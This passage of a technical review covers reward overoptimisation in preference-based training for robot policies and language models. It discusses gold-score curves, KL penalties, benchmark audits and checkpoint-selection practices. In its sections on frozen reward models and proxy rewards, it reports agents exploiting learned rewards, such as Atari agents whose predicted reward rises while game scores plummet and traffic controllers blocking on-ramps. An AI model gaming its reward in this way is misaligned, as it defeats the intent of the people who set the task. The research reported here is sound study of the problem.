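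Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing the true score peaking at an intermediate distance. However, the distance describes the weights that the policy should imitate, not the trained policy. The fall in score at low effective sample sizes may also just be overfitting, since at 5% of 50 labels, only the segments from two or three comparisons matter.

Taranovic and colleagues also tested weighting each step by its own estimated advantage instead of its segment's total. The labels apply to whole segments, and different combinations of step values can add up to the same total, so the labels don't determine the value of each step. Weighting steps separately cut the average success rate from 78% to 67% with 500 labels, and from 51% to 40% with 50. The researchers expect the result to depend on the data, because every recording came from a policy of fairly constant quality.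 Separate weighting would probably do better if good and bad actions alternated within a segment.

### When the policy is supposed to leave the reference behaviour

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes moving away from the reference policy the goal, whereas so far it has been a risk to control. The experiments start from a robot policy that can already do a task and try to give it a habit it almost never shows, such as lifting a bowl much higher on the way to the stove.

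Their method works in rounds. In most of the simulated experiments, the policy performs the task 40 times, and a program ranks the successful attempts by the preferred quality, such as height, and selects the top 40%. The network then learns to imitate two sets of recordings: the preferred attempts, and all successful attempts so far. To choose an action, the method exaggerates the difference between the network's two predictions, by a factor of 5 in these experiments. The next round starts from the resulting policy. The exaggeration is deliberate, unlike the similar overshoot of a contrastive loss.

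Rho and colleagues prove that, in an ideal version of this method, more exaggeration can't reduce the preferred quality. Let $U$ be that quality and $g(U)$ the chance that the program selects an attempt with quality $U$. With strength $w$, the new policy produces each attempt with a probability proportional to its old probability times $g(U)^w$. The average quality then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[U] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(U, \log g(U)\big) \ge 0$$

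The covariance can't be negative, because a higher-quality attempt is at least as likely to be in the top group. The proof assumes that the network reproduces both distributions exactly, even for behaviour that is rare in its training data. It also covers only the quality that $U$ measures.

That guarantee doesn't cover task success, which fell. In simulation with PI0.5, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, the bowl's maximum height rose by 65% within 320 attempts. In most of these experiments, the success rate stayed above 90% in the early rounds, which produced about half of the total change. Further rounds lowered it by 20% to 30%, even though the program had selected only successful attempts. On a real arm, a cube's maximum height rose from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm after 150 ranked attempts, and the success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

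Whether this counts as overoptimisation depends on which score is the gold return. The policy kept improving when scored by height but got worse when scored by the reward for putting the bowl on the stove. An experimenter who plotted only the original task reward would conclude that training had gone too far, although the user might accept a few more failures to clear an obstacle.

Rho and colleagues also compared their method with DPO on three simulated arm tasks, giving both the same number of labelled attempts. DPO shifted the behaviour in the right direction, but less than their method did. Their method's largest failure was on a task that rewarded a wider detour on the way to an object, where its success rate fell to about 30%. The starting policy's detours on that task hardly varied, averaging 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm.

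One experiment tested whether variety in the demonstrations matters by training two starting policies on 100 artificial demonstrations each. The bowl's carrying height averaged 15 cm in both sets, but it was spread evenly from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After preference training, the policy that started from the more varied set reached about 24 cm with a success rate above 85%. The other reached only about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to roughly 50%.

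The less varied policy moved less in centimetres, but its performance suffered more. Measured in standard deviations of the demonstrations, it moved further, by about 9 compared with about 6 for the varied policy. KL divergence also measures a shift relative to the reference policy's spread, so it would probably rank the less varied policy as further from its starting point.

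## Curves from learned reward models and language models

For language models, researchers have plotted full curves of true score against KL divergence, both with and without a reward model. In control, several experiments optimise a policy for a separate reward signal until its true return falls. Each of these cases shares some features with reward-free control, though none is an example of it.

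### The original curves

Gao and colleagues drew the first detailed overoptimisation curves in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each, and graded the results with the gold model. Scripted labels in a simulator follow the same design, because one hidden function both produces the labels and grades the policy.

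They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set that policy's gold score to zero. These formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

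The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the first using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the scores up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The second formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it is probably wrong near that point.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting score at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting score at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

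The second peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ was smaller for larger ones. With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.09$, the peak is at a KL of 106 nats, with a gold score of 0.93. If a slightly better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.075, the KL at the peak almost quadruples to 403 nats and the gold score rises to 1.51.

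More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped much more than making four passes through the same ones, which was no better than a single pass. The size of the language model mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

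Gao and colleagues argue that random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the learned reward is then real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the learned reward but never falls. A fall requires errors that grow as responses become less like the training data. The same reasoning applies to a robot policy's implicit reward. Noise alone would waste part of the training, but wrong extrapolation to unfamiliar states and actions could lower the return.

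### Language models without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts without a separate reward model. They used three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven KL weights. For all three, quality rose and then fell as KL increased. At low KL weights, most runs were at their best after 25% of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL kept growing. The policy had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repetition can't explain the decline.

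This timing doesn't carry over to control, where stopping after a quarter of a pass through the data would have been far too early for Hejna and colleagues. They ran the preference stage for 300,000 steps on datasets of 10,000 comparisons, which is at least 30 passes even with one comparison per step, and CPL still beat imitation on every task.

Model size strongly affected overoptimisation. The smallest model moved much further from the reference at the same KL weights and overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. Robot policies are usually far smaller than any of these models, but their tasks are also simpler, so it's hard to say whether they would overoptimise more or less.

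Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't determine its exact shape.

Neither the training loss nor how often the implicit reward ranked comparisons correctly predicted quality well. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The poor prediction probably carries over to control, since Shan and colleagues' diffusion policies also ranked the labelled segments better while their returns collapsed.

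Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that many policies fit the same comparisons. They also found that the models relied on one simple feature, response length, which explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and at smaller KL budgets. Correcting for length during training changed the curve but didn't remove the hump. A robot policy could rely too heavily on speed in the same way if faster segments usually won the comparisons.

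The vertical axis is the weak point of these curves. Rafailov and colleagues had no gold score, so they used a win rate, which is how often GPT-4 rated the model's summary above the one in the dataset. People had labelled the training comparisons, so if GPT-4's ratings differed from theirs on length, for example, the win rate could fall while the summaries were improving by the labellers' standards.

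### Importance-weighted losses

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same gold reward model to label the summaries and to grade the policy, a 3-billion-parameter language model. At a KL weight of 0.01, DPO and most of its regularised variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Among the existing methods, only χPO avoided this. The decline therefore doesn't depend on a mismatch between the model that labels and the model that grades, which makes this experiment the closest language-model counterpart to reward-free training on scripted labels.

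Nguyen and colleagues blame the way DPO restrains the policy. Near the reference policy, the DPO loss contains a term that acts like a KL penalty but covers only the recorded responses. They compared this term's gradient with that of the true reverse KL in a four-action problem. The gradients pointed in nearly the same direction at high KL weights, but at low weights they diverged and could even oppose each other.

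Their fix multiplies each comparison's loss by an importance weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses. The weight makes the recorded pairs approximate a sample from the current policy, and a cap on the weight stops a few pairs from dominating.

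The weighting also limits how far the policy drifts from the reference. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, the log-probability of the preferred action fell by 1 and that of the rejected one by 4. The weight would then be $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, so the comparison would have almost no further effect on training. At the low KL weight, the runs settled at a $d$ of about 5.5, or 30 nats, without anyone checking the gold score. At a KL weight of 0.1, the weighted loss moved further from the reference than the other methods did and reached a higher win rate, so its effect differs from that of a stronger penalty.

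Robot segments would make these weights much less practical. Two 64-step segments contain 128 actions, and if each becomes 10% less likely, the weight falls to about one in 700,000, so a small change in the policy would leave the comparison with almost no weight. The weight corrects only for the actions. A language model's prompts come from the same source whatever the policy does, but a robot segment may start in a state that the new policy never reaches. Correcting for that would require the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures, which is hard to estimate.

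### New labels in every round

Another way to limit overoptimisation is to collect new comparisons on the latest policy's behaviour, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a prediction for this. If each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$ and the constants stay the same, the final score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The distance and score at the peak are then $k$ times as large as with one round. Gao and colleagues expect this to stop holding when the rounds become very short.

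In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small language model and a much larger gold reward model, labelling responses to 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, although the gains faded after three rounds and a little overoptimisation remained. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest.

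The improvement was smaller than the formula predicts, but this wasn't a clean test of the formula. The most reliable version restarted each round from the original policy, whereas the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to a loss of randomness, which leaves the policy with little variety to learn from. Their rounds also ran well past the peak, while the formula's advantage comes from stopping each round early.

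Reward-free control can use new labels in the same way, as Cho and colleagues' online version does. Assmus and colleagues also carry the policy over from round to round, so the failure to recover might affect their approach too. It is unknown whether a policy trained without a reward model would fail in this way, but it would be easy to compare it with one restarted from a saved reference policy.

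### Reward models trained on old behaviour

The same problem appeared in control before anyone drew these curves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained reward models on scripted labels for Atari games and simulated robots. In one test, they collected labels only at the start of training. The policies did poorly on the true reward because they later reached situations that the early labels didn't cover.

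In Pong, some of these policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. An untrained player loses nearly every point, so these policies had improved before they stalled. Because their returns didn't fall, this isn't quite overoptimisation as defined here.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found clearer falls in game score. They froze the final reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They saw no significant improvement in any of the nine games, although this might be expected to be easier than learning the reward and the policy together. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward kept rising while its game score plummeted.

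The reward model was good enough to train the first agent only while new labels kept correcting it, before it was frozen. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen, although performance also dipped temporarily in training with new labels.

These experiments imply that, in reward-free training too, error-free labels don't prevent a fall in true return if they stop covering what the policy does. The size of the fall transfers less well, because a reinforcement-learning agent searches for loopholes by trying millions of actions and repeating whatever the reward model scores highly. A reward-free policy trained only on recordings does no such search, though it can still drift into bad behaviour. The experiments also plot scores against training time and don't report distance from a reference policy.

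### Penalising actions or occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how well different penalties prevent such falls in three control simulators. The policies optimised hand-written proxy rewards that leave out something important:

- **Traffic.** The policy controls a few cars among many human drivers. The proxy rewards average speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, the cars block the on-ramps so that the motorway moves freely.
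- **Pandemic.** The policy sets the level of lockdown. The proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- **Glucose.** The policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin, while the true reward measures health.

The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Every penalty uses the weight that worked best.

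| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, KL between occupancy measures | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Proxy, chi-squared between occupancy measures | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
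| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

All the penalties prevented the collapse, but on the pandemic and glucose tasks the action penalties did no better than the reference policy. The chi-squared occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the glucose task, 84% in traffic and only 11% in the pandemic. Penalising only the states visited did better on the pandemic task but was less reliable in traffic.

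Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a condition under which the true reward can't fall below the reference policy's. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ under the reference policy, and let $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ be the improvements in average true and proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\Big)$$

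Suppose that $r = 0.8$ and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward has improved by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, the bound is −1, which doesn't guarantee any improvement. They show that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a comparable guarantee, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states.

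Some of this applies to reward-free control. The reasons for measuring occupancy concern long tasks, so they hold wherever the reward signal comes from. But the proxies were wrong by design, whereas scripted labels come from the same reward that grades the policy. An occupancy penalty also needs the policy to act in the simulator during training, so methods that use only recordings can't use it. Choosing the best penalty weights required checking the true reward, so the table shows what each penalty can achieve, not what a developer without that reward would get.

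### The KL weight in a diffusion policy

*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) varied the weight of a KL penalty for diffusion policies. The starting policy could push a T-shaped block onto a target. A person labelled 1,024 pairs of states to show that the robot should avoid one corner. Reinforcement learning on a reward model trained on these labels then changed the policy's route.

A large KL weight left the behaviour almost unchanged, while a small one sharply lowered the success rate on the original task. With a suitable weight, the robot learned the new route, and its success rate fell only from 98% to 90%. In a block-stacking task, a preference for well-aligned blocks raised the success rate from 88% to 96%. Well-aligned blocks are also easier to stack, so the preference didn't conflict with the task, and the KL weight had no consistent effect.

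The fall in the pushing task is at least partly due to forgetting. The labels were about the forbidden corner, not the target, so the learned reward gave the policy no incentive to keep pushing the block to the target. Scripted labels from the task's own reward would remove this cause.

Chen and colleagues penalise KL divergence on the actions the policy takes during training, so the penalty grows when the policy takes unfamiliar actions. In Shan and colleagues' reward-free version, the reference policy enters the loss only as a fixed offset on recorded segments, and returns fell on all three running tasks. The success of a KL penalty in reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the KL weight in a reward-free loss will have the same effect.

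### What the cases have in common

| Training | Does the true score fall? | Where is the peak? | Effect of a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a reward model | yes | further away with a better reward model | stops earlier on the same curve |
| Reward-free language model | usually | after 25% to 40% of a pass at low KL weights | higher weights limit the drift |
| Atari with a frozen reward model | clearly in three of nine games | known only in training time | not tested |
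| Traffic, pandemic and glucose | yes | not measured | prevents the fall; improves on the reference in all three when it compares occupancy measures, but only in traffic when it compares actions |
| Diffusion policy with a reward model | yes in pushing, unclear in stacking | not measured | preserves the original skill in pushing |

True reward eventually falls in every setting, but only the language-model experiments locate the peak in nats and directly test whether a KL penalty moves it. Gao and colleagues' penalty worked like early stopping and did not move the peak, although it raised the learned reward at a given KL. Whether the same holds in control needs testing, because Laidlaw and colleagues' results depended so much on the kind of distance they penalised.

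The positions of the peaks in text experiments don't predict where control policies will peak, partly because they vary widely between experiments. Wolf and colleagues' first round collapsed beyond about 200 nats, Nguyen and colleagues' weighted loss settled at about 30, and best-of-60,000 sampling reaches only 10.

The number of decisions also matters. A total of 30 nats averages 0.75 nats per token over a 40-token summary, but only 0.06 nats per step over a 500-step drawer episode, which corresponds to shifting each of the arm's four action numbers by 0.17 standard deviations. If the policy had half as much action noise, the same movements would amount to 120 nats. Language models sampled in the standard way have no equivalent of this arbitrary noise setting.

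The shape of the curve is easier to compare than the position of its peak. If both robot policies have the same fixed noise, the noise level only rescales the KL axis, so ratios between points on that axis stay the same. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, the score returns to its starting value at 4 or 7.4 times the KL of the peak. An experimenter could check a reward-free control policy against those ratios without assuming that a nat is equivalent for robots and language models.

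## Tests of whether the benchmarks can detect the effect

A gold-return curve is informative only if the return depends on what the policy learned from the preferences. On some popular datasets, the return hardly depends on this, because a policy can do well with no information about the task.

### Training with a constant reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked 17 D4RL datasets for this problem. They used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded behaviour and the reward of each recorded step. They compared training with the true rewards, with the dataset's average reward at every step, and with zero reward at every step. The table gives average returns over three seeds for five of the datasets. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy.

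| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 | 4.6% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −286 | 20.0% |
| Maze2D, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |

On hopper-medium, where a one-legged robot has to hop forwards, the constant reward did slightly better than the true one. On maze2d-medium, where a ball has to reach a target, the constant reward did worse than random actions.

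The last column measures how much return is lost without the true reward:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{best}},\ 0)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the highest and lowest of the constant, zero and random results. For maze2d-medium, the degradation is $(134.6 - 44.8)/(134.6 - 30.5)$, or 86%. Shin and colleagues kept only the five of the 17 datasets with a degradation above 20%, so that a learned reward would have enough room to beat an uninformative one.

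The cut-off is a judgement. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), set it at 25% and selected the same five, although the random HalfCheetah recordings only just reach 20% in the later table. A low degradation can also mean that training failed under every reward. With HalfCheetah's expert recordings, the true reward gave a return of only 468, against 4,096 with the medium ones, so we can learn little about the task from the 0% degradation there.

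### Imitation and the survival instinct

Shin and colleagues explain the result by the similarity between offline reinforcement learning and imitation. An offline algorithm can't test unfamiliar actions, so it usually keeps the policy close to the recorded ones. The results in the table come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates each recorded action with the weight

$$w = e^{(G - V(s))/\lambda}$$

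where $G$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\lambda$ is a temperature. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and AWR is exactly behaviour cloning. The "zero" column is therefore the return of a cloned policy, which on hopper-medium is already 84% of what the true reward achieves.

A constant reward can add information when episodes end early, as Hopper's do when the robot falls. Suppose the reward is 1 per step and, from the same state, one recording continues for 300 steps and another for 100. At $\lambda = 100$, the action in the longer recording gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of the other. The policy learns not to fall, which is a large part of hopping well. The Maze2D recordings show a ball travelling between random destinations, so the policy cannot learn the target from imitation or a constant reward.

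Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms, replacing the true reward with zeros, random numbers or its negative. On several datasets these policies still did well, and a few beat policies that had learned from the true reward.

They attribute this to two things. First, offline algorithms are often pessimistic. They assume a low return where they have no data, so the policy learns to avoid any path that leads there. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. Second, the recordings can be biased so that a policy that stays within them does the task well. In hopper-medium, for example, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length.

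In the grid-world example, an agent earns +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava, and recordings in which it touches lava end early. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst possible outcome after a recording ends early. An agent trained with it therefore reaches the key even when the rewards are negated, while a policy cloned from the recordings fails.

The instinct is less helpful when the data contain many ways to survive. In HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, which come from many different policies, training on wrong rewards generally gave worse results than training on the true one. This seems to conflict with Shin and colleagues' 0% for Hopper's medium-replay data. One possible reason is that AWR gained little from the true reward there,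 returning 1,046 against 955 for cloning. A dataset's sensitivity therefore depends on the algorithm, so an experimenter can't simply look it up.

The problem also occurs in Meta-World. Li and colleagues recorded 110 episodes for each of 15 robot-arm tasks and found that the two most clearly pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat behaviour cloning even when given wrong rewards. Successful recordings ended with a signal that the arm could stay at the goal forever, while failed ones timed out after 500 steps, so pessimistic algorithms favoured the successful behaviour.

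They suggest training with wrong rewards as a routine check, and summarise the result as

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - J_{\text{wrong}},\ 0\}}$$

where $J^*$ is the estimated best return and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the lowest true return among the three wrong-reward policies. If the best return is 100, a wrong-reward policy that earns 80 gives a bias of 5, and one that earns nothing gives a bias of 1. The estimate was infinite for the expert recordings of Hopper and Walker2d, where even the worst of the three policies reached the estimated best return.

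### What a flat or falling curve can mean

If the gold return stays level as a policy moves away from the reference, the training method may be robust, or the task may give nearly the same return regardless of the preference labels. On hopper-medium, using the true reward raises the return only 189 points above the cloned policy's, so even a method that learned the preferences perfectly might produce an almost flat curve.

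A drop in return is also ambiguous. The cloned hopper scores 945 points above a random policy, so its return could fall about five times as far as training on the true reward would raise it. Almost any large change to its actions could make it fall over, whichever segments the labels favoured. A curve that drops from the start would show that moving away from the data is harmful, but not that the policy had learned the wrong thing from the preferences.

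The maze dataset is better suited to separating the two. Its cloned policy does slightly worse than a random one and 100 points worse than a policy trained on the true reward. If the return rose from 35 to 120 and then fell to 60, the rise would show that the policy had learned something from the labels, and the fall would show that further training had reversed most of that gain.

This matters for Shan and colleagues' diffusion policies, which lost much of their return on HalfCheetah and Hopper under reverse KL. Both tasks used medium-replay recordings, well below Shin and colleagues' threshold. The policies may have lost return mainly by leaving the data. However, the forward-KL version gained 65% on Hopper, so that method had more room to improve than the AWR audit suggests.

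### How far the audit applies to reward-free training

The findings about the recordings also apply to preference training, because a cloned policy earns the same return whether that or offline reinforcement learning comes next. If cloning already does nearly as well as the best behaviour that the data support, preference training can raise the return only slightly.

The survival instinct probably doesn't carry over to reward-free policies. Li and colleagues point out that it depends on planning ahead and that imitating recorded actions one step at a time doesn't generally produce it. CPL's bias term and a forward-KL penalty both encourage recorded actions in recorded states, but neither accounts for where an action leads. Regret labels contain some of this information, because an action that leads to a fall has high regret, but they cover only recorded segments. A reward-free policy could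 therefore fail on a dataset where pessimistic offline algorithms do well under almost any reward.

The audit also needs a different design, because reward-free training has no rewards to replace. With a constant reward, any two complete 64-step segments have the same partial return, so a program that labels pairs by return would label every pair a tie. The closest equivalent is to corrupt the labels.

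In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets because training on wrong rewards can still produce such high scores on D4RL. For eight Meta-World tasks, they used recordings of another policy as it learned, which mix poor and good behaviour. Averaged over these tasks, offline reinforcement learning succeeded in 86% of episodes with the true reward, but in only 40% with an ordinary reward model trained on 500 comparisons. Their own method, which ranks each new segment against several earlier ones, reached 75%. The score on these tasks clearly depends on how well a method uses the labels.

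They then flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. Success rates fell, but less for their method than for a reward model trained on separate pairs. These experiments used reward models, but the same test works for a reward-free policy. If its return hardly changes as more labels are flipped, the labels probably weren't contributing much.

### Choosing a checkpoint by gold return

Even on a sensitive task, the choice of which policy to report can hide a fall in performance. Hejna and colleagues report CPL results as the highest average over eight neighbouring checkpoints. The two invented runs below, each with 60 checkpoints, show how this can happen. Success rates are in per cent.

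| Checkpoints | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 60 | 60 |
| 11–20 | 80 | 68 |
| 21–30 | 70 | 74 |
| 31–40 | 50 | 76 |
| 41–50 | 40 | 76 |
| 51–60 | 30 | 76 |
| Best eight-checkpoint average | 80 | 76 |
| Last eight-checkpoint average | 30 | 76 |

A paper that reported only the best average would rank run A first, even though run A ended with half its starting success rate.

Hejna and colleagues chose their rule because evaluating CPL and P-IQL, their reward-model baseline, after a fixed amount of training could be unfair to CPL. Supervised methods such as CPL can overfit quickly, while P-IQL takes much longer. They also thought averaging each seed's best checkpoint would be too generous. Their rule assumes that a developer can stop before overfitting begins, which is hard to do without the gold return.

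Hejna and colleagues were right to average scores before picking the best one. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50% and each checkpoint were tested on 25 episodes, the best of 60 checkpoints would score about 73% by luck alone. Averaging over eight checkpoints and four seeds before taking the maximum, as they do, reduces the expected score to about 53%. Their rule is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it can't measure a decline because it reports only the maximum.

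Other researchers report results from the end of training. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most offline methods train for a fixed number of steps and evaluate the last policy. Choi and colleagues average the last five policies. On the Sweep task with 500 comparisons, their method finished at 78%, compared with 80% for the ordinary reward model, although its best checkpoint was competitive. A reader would need the full training curve to see this difference between the final and best checkpoints.

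### Tuning, seeds and baselines

Tuning the regularisation strength on the gold return has a similar effect. If five KL weights end with returns between 1,500 and 3,100 and the paper reports only the best one, readers don't see the runs that overoptimised. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how closely to follow the original policy as arguably the most important setting, and one that developers can't realistically tune offline. To tune it, they would need to know when their offline estimate of the return stops being reliable. However, *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that offline estimates can rank policies reliably if researchers choose the algorithm and the estimator carefully.

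*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) found that many papers do not report how many simulator episodes were used for tuning. The amount of tuning can affect the ranking of methods as well as their scores. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), the preferred algorithm on Hopper could change with the number of policies tested. Jackson and colleagues propose plotting the score against the number of tuning episodes.

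They also found that a few more episodes can make the choice worse. Some policies they trained on hopper-medium, which they call distractor policies, had lower average returns than others but higher returns in their best episodes. In an invented example, one policy always scores 80, while seven distractors score 100 in 30% of episodes and 40 in the rest, averaging 58. A researcher who runs each policy once and keeps the highest scorer has a 92% chance of choosing a distractor. With only one distractor, the chance would be 30%.

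An experiment with few seeds can miss a collapse. If a quarter of training runs collapse, there is a 42% chance that none of three runs will, and about a 6% chance that none of ten will. Shin and colleagues used three seeds, Hejna and colleagues three or four in their main experiments, Choi and colleagues six, and Taranovic and colleagues ten.

A weak baseline can make a new method look resistant to overoptimisation. Hejna and colleagues tuned all their methods on 10,000 comparisons and kept the same settings when they added more. P-IQL sometimes performed worse with the extra comparisons. On Door Open, its reward-model loss was near zero with two comparisons per segment but about 0.16 with sixteen. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the reward model was underfitting, so its worse performance doesn't show that more comparisons harm reward-model training in general.

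The results for the reward-free method DPPO are harder to explain. Taranovic and colleagues attribute its failure to the missing unlabelled recordings, but it also averaged only about 15% on Choi and colleagues' eight arm tasks, where such recordings were available. The method may depend on features of the datasets its developers used, or it may need new settings for these tasks. It did outperform Choi and colleagues' method on Box Close with a different set of recordings and 500 comparisons, succeeding in 41% of episodes against 25%.

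*CORL* (2022), a library of offline algorithms, closely matched the published D4RL results and sometimes exceeded them, so weak reproduction isn't inevitable. Jackson and colleagues still object to copying baseline scores from earlier papers, because the original experiments may have used different amounts of tuning.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Five additions to an overoptimisation experiment would remove much of this ambiguity.

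| Control | Result to look for | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the return falls as much as with real labels at the same distance | leaving the data does the damage |
| Imitation of preferred segments only | the return falls with the contrastive loss but not with imitation | pushing down rejected segments does the damage |
| Offline training with constant and zero rewards | the return is close to that with the true reward | the labels have little to add |
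| Final and best checkpoints | the final return is clearly lower in most seeds | training went past its peak |
| Recordings of mixed quality | the curve rises before it falls | the labels taught the policy something before the decline |

Shuffled labels are the most direct test, but how to shuffle depends on the dataset. If each segment appears in only one comparison, the experimenter can flip each label with a probability of one half. If the program compared every pair, random flips would create contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of segment scores can fit these, so the policy might move less than it does with real labels. In that case, shuffling the scores among the segments and then regenerating the labels is better, because it gives a consistent but meaningless ranking.

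The experimenter should also compare the runs at equal distance from the reference policy rather than after equal training time. Even with meaningless labels, CPL's bias term favours recorded actions, much as imitation does, so the run with shuffled labels might keep its return only because its policy hardly moved. If that run never gets as far from the reference as the run with real labels, the experimenter can weaken the regularisation in both.

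Imitating only the preferred segments uses the same labels without directly lowering the probability of any action. Hejna and colleagues also ran a stronger baseline, which clones the recorded episodes with the highest true reward. It uses reward information that the preference method doesn't have, so it helps show how well imitation alone could perform. CPL consistently beat it in their experiments, which suggests that CPL did more than copy the best recordings.

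The constant-reward control needs an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm. If episodes can end early, it also needs the zero-reward run for comparison, because the difference between the two runs shows how much of the return comes from learning to survive.

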